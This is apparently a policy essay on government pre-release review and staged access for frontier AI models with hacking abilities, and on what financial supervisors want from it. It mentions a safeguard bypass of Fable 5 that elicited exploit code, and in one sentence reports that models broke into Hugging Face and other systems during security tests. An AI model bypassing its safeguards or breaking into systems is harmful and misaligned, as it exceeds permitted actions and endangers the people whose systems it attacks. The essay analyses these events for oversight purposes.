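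Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm advising companies on the order, stresses how unusual it is to put an intelligence agency in charge of judging commercial products when the government has a civilian standards body. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them, and the public cannot comment on them as it can on most federal standards. The firm also expects foreign developers to hesitate before submitting a model to an American spy agency. But the choice follows from the argument about secret knowledge, because a review meant to use what only the NSA knows has to involve the NSA and keep some of the reasoning secret.

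A more practical gap is that the order specifies how a model comes under review, but sets no standard that the model or its safeguards must meet and no consequence for a bad result.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury its larger role by requiring it to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real, and decides which to fix first and how patches reach users.

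Suppose three AI companies and a large bank all scan the same free software library in the same week. Its two volunteer maintainers get four reports of the same flaw, each in a different format, and thirty reports of trivial flaws. A clearinghouse could divide the scanning among the four organizations, send one confirmed report and tell the maintainers to fix that flaw first because payment systems depend on the library. This would also ease the European Systemic Risk Board's worry about too many critical patches arriving at once, because one body would see the whole queue.

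The queue also lists unrepaired flaws that could be used to break into systems. Ropes & Gray warns members that a court could later demand the records, and advises them to check whether the 2015 law protecting companies that share threat information covers everything they hand over. The NSA's presence raises a different concern. The agency uses flaws for spying as well as helping to fix them, so members have to trust that it will not ask anyone to slow a repair. Anthropic promised in June to take part.

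### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May but pulled out hours before. He said the US was ahead of China and he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration had reportedly also considered mandatory reviews but dropped them.

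The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The final text allows 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treats the cut as a win for business. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, agrees but calls it a minor one. The government still sets the standard and helps pick the partners, and companies still fear that a voluntary scheme will become compulsory.

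Thirty days may be long enough for a test. It is close to the 20 business days that outside evaluators get under one reading of the EU's code of practice. Ninety days would have hurt a developer's competitive position much more, if Amodei is right that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it would also have given the government time to test the safeguards, ask for changes and test again, which in June took more than two weeks for a single weakness.

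### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted defenders. In the weeks before launch, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

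At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national's access to its Fable and Mythos models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its national security export controls. These controls normally stop technology from leaving the country, but US rules also count giving it to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

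The government was concerned about a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, supported the order, writing that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

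Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. It argued that the weakness was narrow because it opened up only one kind of answer, not the full range of hacking skills that the filters guard. It also said that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick, and that if recalling a product over such a finding became the general rule, nearly every new release in the industry would stop. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent and fair process.

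On 26 June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Wingrove and Metz report. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the main question is who has access to the model. Officials were less worried about a vetted American infrastructure company using the dangerous Mythos 5 than about people anywhere in the world using the filtered Fable 5.

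The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company also agreed to give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards, to tell officials about serious ways around its filters, and to set aside computing power for their tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents the security commitments as the condition for dropping the controls. Lutnick's public explanation was vaguer, saying on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

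### Was the June order justified?

Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, and it is fairly damaging to the government's case. When the company ran the reported tasks on older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and judged both extremely strong. If all this is right, the order kept almost no capability from attackers, while defenders lost a working tool for two weeks.

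The government never published its own technical case. It may have had classified reasons, such as knowledge that a group was about to use the technique. But a claim of secret knowledge is the only part of the argument for government review that outsiders cannot test, and in June they had to trust an administration that was in court against the same company. Chatham House called the government's approach volatile and bad for security, partly because a clampdown just before or after release does not slow development of the next model.

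Export control was also a poor fit for the problem. On paper, the order barred a French bank's security team from using the model but allowed an American criminal to use it. The Commerce Department used export control because it was the tool available, and it worked on Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart.

Testing before launch had not prevented any of this, although the US government had taken part in it. The two sides had never agreed on how bad a weakness must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic says no developer can make a model fully resistant to such tricks, and if so, "has anyone found a way around the filters?" is a useless test, because the answer will always be yes sooner or later. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has since begun drafting a scale with four measures:

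- how far the trick takes an attacker beyond tools that anyone can already get;
- how many kinds of attack it opens up;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn the trick into an attack;
- how easily other people could find or copy it.

On Anthropic's account, the June weakness would score close to zero on the first measure, which should be decisive regardless of its other scores. A trick that let beginners attack many kinds of banking software on the first try would score high on at least the first three measures. A government reviewer could use such a scale as easily as a company could, and it would supply some of the exit test that the executive order lacks. But the companies under review are writing the scale, which is an obvious drawback.

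### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Anthropic's models were under restriction, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that complying was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible.

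OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing it to officials for a month and had thought it might have to release it in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Accounts of that approval differ in tone. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the companies as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman wrote in a staff memo, described by Quartz (2026), that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names and the government gave feedback, which would fit either account.

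OpenAI's rules did not require the restriction. The company judged the strongest version, Sol, to be below its "Critical" cyber threshold because, in tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack unaided. However, OpenAI cited its uncertainty about such tests as a reason for a phased release. It also wrote that government control of access should not become the "long-term default" because such control keeps the best tools from defenders and others.

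CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the model would be available to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", but the White House objected to the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," an official says in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the companies.

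### What "voluntary" meant in practice

Legally, the official was right about OpenAI. No statute or order made it wait, and it could have launched on 26 June. But two weeks before that date, the same government had taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market with a few hours' notice, which made its request to OpenAI harder to refuse.

The executive order did not rule this out. Section 3(c) stops officials from reading section 3 as a power to license models, but section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws, and export control is one of them. So although the order itself was voluntary throughout, the government still had a compulsory power, which it used ten days after issuing the order. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, calls it an informal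 one with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan, who quote them both, also report critics' fear that a company that loses a decision has no published criteria to cite and nowhere to appeal.

That is a little too strong as a description of the whole system. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and OpenAI cooperated partly because it expected that to bring a wide release sooner. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release in July without any public quarrel, as Forlini (2026) notes in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. But Anthropic got an order, OpenAI a request with a customer list, and Google apparently neither. An outsider could not have predicted these differences from the models' abilities.

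The framework was supposed to make the process repeatable. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline two days earlier, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

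Little else is public. The threshold is classified under the order. The framework is not classified, but the administration decided to show it only to companies in the process. That decision drew immediate criticism, followed on 9 September by ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Based on the order, the framework should cover confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property during the 30 days. It is unknown which trusted partners will get early access, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, which would mean that it put the practice of June and July in writing, including the parts that companies disliked.

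Ropes & Gray had predicted in June that the scheme would become harder to stay out of even without new law. When most large developers take part, customers, insurers and courts start to treat participation as what a careful company does, and a developer that stays out has to explain why. This partly serves supporters of government review, because it gives the state influence over careful companies that value their reputation, but a developer that does not care what the US government thinks can still ignore the scheme.

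### The White House Accord

The administration then moved some of the checking back to the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of all kinds. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves, though the text mentions possible future laws.

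A task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whose appointment Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*, took charge of the follow-up. It began work in October with a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it agreed dates with the six signatories:

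| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. None of the five commitments sets a condition that must be met before a release. The case for government review also rests partly on the government's classified knowledge and its independence from the companies' business, and an auditor hired and paid by the company has neither advantage. Such auditors could still give companies that have had no outside reviewers the kind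 of review that Anthropic gets from its outside reviewers now.

### Testing in Britain and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute works much as CAISI does, by agreement with developers and with no legal power to demand a model or stop a launch. In late 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's work on Fable's safeguards shows that a second government can add another skilled team with no stake in American politics. Events in June also showed that the arrangement is fragile, because an order against foreign nationals shuts out foreign testers.

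The EU, by contrast, imposes binding duties on developers but does not review models before release. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its abilities are among the most advanced, and the law presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. The term covers large-scale harm to health, safety or society, so it is broader here than in finance. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

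The code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must always assess four dangers, including help with cyberattacks, and may go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable by criteria they set in advance. They must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it enters the EU market, though in some cases they can send an interim report then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model enters the market. It can follow up by asking questions, running its own evaluation, imposing fines or requesting that the company withdraw the model.

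| Body | What it sees before release | Can it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Models from developers that have agreed to testing | No, though its parent department can impose export controls |
| NSA (US) | Covered frontier models that developers choose to offer, for up to 30 days before other partners | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Models from developers that agree to testing | No |
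| AI Office (EU) | Notification, and a report by the time of market entry | Not in advance; the Commission can act afterwards |

The European system is legally stricter, and Ropes & Gray contrasts its mandatory rules with the voluntary American order. But it was the US government that took a model away from users in June. The EU's rules apply to every large developer that sells in Europe and specify what each must document. They leave the first judgement of a model's safety to its developer, so on whether government should review models before release, they are closer to the developers' view than their reputation suggests.

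### The case for binding powers

Many who want government review think the events of June showed why such review needs a statute. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Defense One that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but that the decision on Anthropic's models did not follow a clear process applied impartially. Anthropic, though itself subject to the order, asked for much the same. A statute would give officials a power they now lack, but it would also require them to give reasons, treat rival companies alike and defend their decisions in court.

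The other reason is that developers can refuse voluntary testing. Five companies had agreed to CAISI's tests by May, and they are probably not the ones to worry about most. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would require the Energy Department to run compulsory reviews of advanced AI systems. Senate negotiators drafted a broader bill in September. It would place a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.

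Congress has not passed either. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote in mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the wider talks had stalled by the end of the month. A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) describes in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

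Any such law would need rules for when to hold a model back and when to release it, and last summer's practice is a rough starting point. Officials held a model back when its hacking ability was near the frontier and they doubted its safeguards or had not finished testing them. They released it first to named American defenders, then to everyone once the developer had repaired the known weakness or CAISI had completed its tests. This would be a workable standard if it were written down with a scale for weaknesses and a time limit for the government. The time limit matters because an agency is blamed for letting a harmful model through but hardly at all for delaying a useful one, so without a deadline it has little reason to avoid delay.

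The law Amodei proposed in November would let the government halt training as well as control releases. The reasoning is that some of the danger comes before release, through theft of the weights, misuse by staff or the model's own actions. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then admitted that three similar break-ins had happened during its own security tests. A review that begins 30 days before the first partners get access would come too late for such cases.

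However, a power to halt training would be far harder for the state to use. Inspectors would have to follow a model while it is still changing and predict abilities that nobody has yet measured. A company would lose weeks of sales if a finished product were delayed by mistake, but a mistaken halt to training could leave it behind its rivals, so it would fight the halt in court. A halt would also face larger political obstacles. Trump rejected a 90-day voluntary window because it might slow the US down against China, and Chatham House considers Anthropic's call for a global pause unacceptable to his administration. Anthropic could accept a halt more easily if its rivals had to stop as well, but an American law would bind only developers that American courts can reach.

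## The view that financial authorities need early information and even access

Even a strong American law would leave most of the world's financial authorities dependent on decisions made in the United States. The banks and payment systems they supervise run much the same software as American ones, so a model that finds flaws in that software concerns them too. These authorities have no say in when an American company releases such a model, and they may hear of it late. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), described how he had learned of it. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes him as saying that "you wake up to find" what Anthropic may have built. He thought that had been the previous Friday, three days after the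 announcement.

If one of the world's best-connected central bankers learned of the model that way, a supervisor in a small country could hardly expect better. People who hold this third view want authorities to know about such a model before its release. Some also want the authorities, or the banks they oversee, to be able to use it.

### Why a supervisor would want a warning

In the invented case of the payment software that forty banks use, the maker knows its customers and each bank knows its own systems, but they might not know that six of the forty also process payments for two hundred smaller banks. The blogger elmerdata, in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, points out that a bank cannot tell how far its weaknesses overlap with everyone else's, because that depends on what the others bought. A supervisor can ask all the banks and combine their answers.

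The supervisor could then act on a warning before the flaw became public, for example by spreading the repairs over several weekends and starting with the six banks on which others depend. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, told British MPs in July that a firm's systems are more likely to fail while it is upgrading them, even if nobody attacks (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). If all forty banks took their payment systems down on the same weekend, they might cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. The central bank could meanwhile prepare to lend to any bank whose incoming payments got stuck.

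Central banks could be victims too. The Bank of England runs the system through which British banks settle large payments with each other. In July, Bailey publicly rejected a newspaper writer's claim that the Bank's own cyber defences were unsophisticated. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) wants both public and private operators of payment and settlement systems to review their defences against frontier models. Like a commercial bank, a central bank that runs such a system needs to know about a flaw because it may have to install the patch.

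This argument depends on authorities knowing more about the financial system than they do. elmerdata notes that in October 2025 the FSB itself found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI and which suppliers they share. How early a warning can come is also limited. When an MP asked Bailey in July what regulators had failed to foresee, he answered that the developers had been surprised too, and that he had discussed this with Amodei. If so, Anthropic could not have warned anyone much before its own tests showed what the model could do, but it could have told more authorities between those tests and the announcement.

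### What Bailey has asked for

Bailey put the authorities' case to governments in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, which the FSB published on 31 August. He called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern" for the financial system. He wrote that these models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks and so damage confidence across markets, especially because finance relies on a few technology suppliers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes his warning that the risks "will not respect national borders".

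Bailey wrote that many countries have no protocols for overseeing how companies build, release and deploy the most capable models, and that supporting safe and responsible release "on a global basis" should be a priority. His criticism is fair even of countries that have done a lot. The United States has the most elaborate scheme for reviewing models before release, but it is voluntary and gives bank supervisors no specified role. Britain's testers rely on developers' consent.

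But Bailey did not describe the protocols he wanted. A developer that wished to comply would need to know how many days' notice to give, which authority to contact, what happens if an authority objects, and whether to hand over test results, a list of affected software or the model itself. The letter covers frontier AI in three paragraphs and, as elmerdata observes, announces no rule, stress test or data collection. Its readers, finance ministers and central bankers, mostly have no power over AI releases. They can raise the matter with colleagues who do, which may be all Bailey expected.

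Bailey was more specific about what financial firms should do. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) highlights his request that they be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software on them. A bank that can do this can recover even if an attacker has corrupted everything it was running. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey also wanted firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". This goes beyond ordinary contingency planning because a bank's fallback is often another bank or supplier, which might be down for the same reason.

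Bailey's statements as governor made his position on release somewhat clearer. In July he told Daily Mail readers that the Bank wanted stronger international coordination in testing frontier models "before wider deployment" (Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*), which fits a staged release well. By mid-September he was calling the latest advances an "OMG moment", according to Hunt and Koopman (2026), in *Andrew Bailey*. On 30 September he published an article on the Bank's website about models that help to improve themselves. He feared a "closed loop" in which a model increasingly governs itself and people lose the ability to step in.

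Bailey wanted to start with "rigorous model testing", before and after deployment, so that "intervention is both possible and effective". Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reports that he thought a formal regulatory framework might follow in time but was not the right place to begin. Lyon (2026), in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*, adds that he wanted an agreed way for regulators and policymakers to test such models and intervene in them. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, calls this a "kill switch", though it is unclear whether Bailey meant a literal switch or something closer to a power to suspend access.

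It makes sense to put testing before regulation because a rule written now would have to name abilities and safeguards that may be out of date within months, whereas a tester can examine whatever model arrives next. But a tester with no legal power gets only the models that somebody agrees to hand over. City AM, the London newspaper that published Lyon's article, had by then run a story headlined "White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety watchdog". If Washington can do that, testing, which is Bailey's starting point, depends on American consent, and Britain could lose it in the kind of dispute where it would most want its own tests.

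The financial authorities' requests concern the conditions for releasing models in general, and neither Bailey nor the ESRB has asked for a particular model to be delayed. The interventions against named models in June came from the Commerce Department and the White House, and ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. A supervisor might have good reason not to name a model, since publicly calling for its delay because banks are unprepared would also alert depositors to that problem.

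The FSB has not yet turned the request about release into anything a developer could follow. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists the reports that Bailey sent to the G20 in October. The one on AI sets out sound practices for adopting it responsibly, on which the FSB had been consulting since June. It covers how banks and insurers use AI in their own business, an area where the FSB has long experience and its members have real powers. On frontier models, the FSB had said in August only that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

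### The ESRB's argument for access

In its warning of 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board goes further than asking for information and calls for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to newly developed frontier models.

A small number of companies make frontier AI models, and several of them worry that their next models may be too powerful for unrestricted public access. The ESRB therefore thinks restricted access is likely to continue. Because the leading companies are outside the EU, companies or governments elsewhere will decide which Europeans get access. The ESRB also thinks attackers will probably obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, their own development or open release. A bank outside the restricted group would then face attackers with such a model before it had used one to look for its own flaws.

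The EU's single market allows a bank based in one member country to do business in all the others under common rules. The ESRB argues that giving access only to some kinds of institution, or only in selected countries, would help to break up this market in finance and make it less liquid and less deep. The ESRB does not explain how in its warning, but one possibility is that banks in one country could scan their systems with the best model while banks in another could not. A pension fund placing a large deposit would then have a new reason to prefer the first country. Lenders might charge banks in the second country more, or stop dealing with them overnight after a rumour of an attack. Banks of equal financial strength would then pay different rates to borrow because of where a foreign company had granted access.

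This is plausible, though nobody has shown that it happened in 2026. Investors may not notice unequal access that lasts only a few months, and they would first have to know who had the model. The argument about weak links needs fewer assumptions. The ESRB points out that some institutions have less money and fewer specialists, and that many defence costs are fixed, so they weigh more on a small bank than on a large one. Because institutions depend on each other, the least protected may affect the stability of the whole system. An attacker who cannot get into a large bank directly may get in through a small firm that the bank trusts.

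The same observation weakens the case for access as a remedy. A savings bank with two security staff could receive the model and have nobody to run it, check its findings or install the patches. It would probably gain more if its software supplier had the model, or if someone scanned its systems for it.

The ESRB also does not define "adequate and proportionate", which could mean that the European Central Bank gets to test a model, that every large bank in the EU gets an account, or both. No EU financial body can oblige an American company to provide either. The Commission's power under the AI Act to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled does not help a bank that cannot get the model. Threatening to close the EU market might persuade a company that wants to sell there, but closing it would leave European defenders with even less access.

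### Who lacked Mythos, and for how long

The ESRB's fear about selected countries was true when it adopted its warning. Apart from the launch partners, Anthropic's April group consisted of organisations that build or maintain critical software. A bank in Madrid or Toronto that buys most of its software would not fit that description. Unless it had another arrangement, such a bank had to wait at least until Anthropic widened the group in early June, about eight weeks later.

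A foreign institution that gained access at that point soon lost it, because US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Mythos between 12 and 30 June. Such an institution could have used the model for perhaps one of the twelve weeks from the announcement to the lifting of the controls. Seers, reporting for Reuters on Bailey's letter, recalled the period when access was open only to US nationals.

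Authorities depended on similar decisions by others. Bailey had to request a briefing for the FSB's members in May. Even a full briefing would have reached only some of the countries concerned, because the FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and looser contact, through regional groups, with about 70 more. Central banks in those 70 supervise banks that use the same operating systems as banks in the member countries.

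The position had improved by mid-July, three months after the announcement. The Treasury Committee's MPs had asked what access firms had to frontier models, and Benjamin told them that firms were testing "those types of capabilities" on their own systems. He did not say which models or which firms, so his answer does not show that British banks had Mythos itself, or that small banks had anything comparable.

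Exclusion should be less common now that the US controls have ended and Anthropic and OpenAI have published conditions under which organisations can apply for access without an invitation. Being able to apply helps a regional bank more than lobbying would. For the most sensitive work, however, access still depends partly on the US government, which helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier. A foreign central bank that wanted to test its own payment system with the best tool would presumably need, in effect, US officials' permission.

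### Protection and leaks

Anthropic and the US government had a reason to keep the group small. Each new recipient can use the model to protect itself and perhaps others, but it can also lose a password, employ a dishonest contractor or talk to a journalist. The risk adds up even if each recipient is careful. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious leak in any month, and that leaks are independent. With 50 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a month is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. Real recipients differ widely, and the bank with the weakest security most needs protection but is also most likely to leak.

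The damage a leak does depends on what the recipient has. Someone who hears only that a powerful model is coming can reveal the news early or start a rumour, which can do harm in banking. Bloomberg learned of the April meeting between US officials and bank chiefs from people familiar with it. If an outsider gains access to a partner's account, the developer can close it once it notices. A leaked list of unpatched flaws is much worse, because nobody can take it back and every bank on the list stays exposed until its patch is ready.

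This makes both the ESRB's demand for access and the FSB's call for global arrangements look harder to meet. Access for "the Union and its Member States" could mean 27 governments, each with its own finance ministry, supervisor and cyber agency. The FSB's members include Chinese authorities. Anthropic could tell all of them that a model with strong hacking abilities exists and when to expect more patches. It could not sensibly send all of them the details of flaws in Western payment software, and the US government would not let it. A global arrangement is therefore likely to include little detail, with close allies sharing the details among themselves and leaving out the countries with the least protection of their own.

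The protection that each new recipient adds also falls as the group grows, at least if the developer starts with the recipients that can protect the most others. Giving the model to the maker of the payment software could protect all forty banks that use it, including those that learn of the flaw only when the patch arrives. Giving it to the banks as well would add less, mainly by finding flaws in programs they wrote themselves and mistakes in how they set up their systems. These weaknesses are real, and old banks have many old programs, but each weakness usually threatens only one bank. A supervisor could arrange for a trusted tester to scan small banks that cannot do it themselves. The tester would then hold a list of every flaw it found and would need to guard that list closely.

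This suggests a criterion for widening restricted access that neither Bailey nor the ESRB has written down but that fits what both want. Access should go next to the organisation whose failure would stop the most other institutions from working, whatever country it is in, provided it can keep information confidential and has the staff to act on what it finds. A European clearing house, which guarantees trades between buyers and sellers, would come before a mid-sized American bank. Supervisors would rank the organisations, since they know which ones depend on which, and the developer would still decide whom to trust.

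For general release, Bailey's test would require that independent testers have examined the model and that someone can still intervene if the testers turn out to be wrong. The authorities' wider argument adds a second condition, that operators of the most important payment and settlement systems have had a chance to use the model, or its findings, before attackers do. Benjamin made the same case to MPs, saying that early access gives defenders time to find their weaknesses and prepare to patch faster. This condition needs an end date as much as a government review does, because a cautious supervisor could always find another operator that was not ready.

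### What supervisors have demanded of banks

Supervisors have been much firmer with banks, over which they do have power. The European Central Bank told the largest euro-area banks to assess the changing threat without delay and to draw up a comprehensive plan of concrete measures against it by 31 October 2026. The European Systemic Risk Board wants supervisors to make sure that banks' boards are fully committed to this work and set money aside for it.

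Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, moved faster, publishing a bulletin in April, the month of the Mythos announcement, and updating it on 13 July. The bulletin names Mythos Preview as a model that can "identify, chain, and generate vulnerability exploits at machine speed". Chaining means combining several flaws into one attack. According to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, the office tied its advice to three existing guidelines, on cyber risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers. Relying on existing guidelines is quick and gives banks something familiar to work with, but it assumes that rules from before Mythos are broadly right and that banks mainly need to follow them faster.

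The Bank of England takes a similar line. Banks must prove that they can detect attacks, patch quickly and recover, through stress tests and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Bobby Dean, one of the MPs who questioned Bailey in July, recalled that regulators had earlier told the Committee that their existing frameworks were adequate and did not need to refer to any particular technology. Bailey did not clearly say whether he still believed that. He distinguished the cyber threat from banks' own use of AI, then discussed the race between attackers and defenders.

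All these demands make sense whatever one thinks of staged release, because attackers will get good models sooner or later. But they fall on institutions that did not build the models and may not be able to use them. A bank without access has to plan its defence against a tool it has never tried, guessing how many flaws the tool would find in its systems and how long repairs would take. If its supervisor has not been briefed, it will struggle to judge whether the plan is good.

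Britain could bring AI developers closer to financial supervision through its critical third parties regime, which lets regulators oversee outside companies on which the financial system depends. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry in April for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. Bringing them in would give supervisors regular contact with those companies, rather than contact only after news has broken. But the regime covers services that British finance already relies on, so it would not obviously let the Bank of England see a model that no British bank had yet been allowed to use.

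## The view that models should be released widely without delay

Supporters of immediate release want a developer to open a frontier model to everyone, or at least to every defender who asks, as soon as it is ready, because they think that withholding it harms defenders more than attackers. They would rather have no list of early users, whereas the financial authorities would improve the list to help banks that lack access.

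### How far supporters would go

Few critics of release controls reject every kind of staging, but Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, comes close. The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack* reports that he believes unrestricted models with downloadable weights are vital for cyber defence. David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, opposes any agency that would test and approve models. In a post quoted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), he says frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

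Security researchers tend to be more moderate. Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, wants frontier models opened to the largest and most varied group of defenders possible, but would support locking one down if the evidence justified it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the US government's June order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Yet Stamos speaks well of Project Glasswing, a staged release.

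Many who hold this view also accept secrecy about individual flaws. Unlike withholding a model, keeping a flaw secret until its patch is ready doesn't take a tool away from defenders. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. In June she called for defenders to get their access back, "including within Project Glasswing". In a later Luta Security post, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she asks for broad defender access as fast as possible and for looser filters, though she would keep some of them.

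### Defenders outside the chosen group

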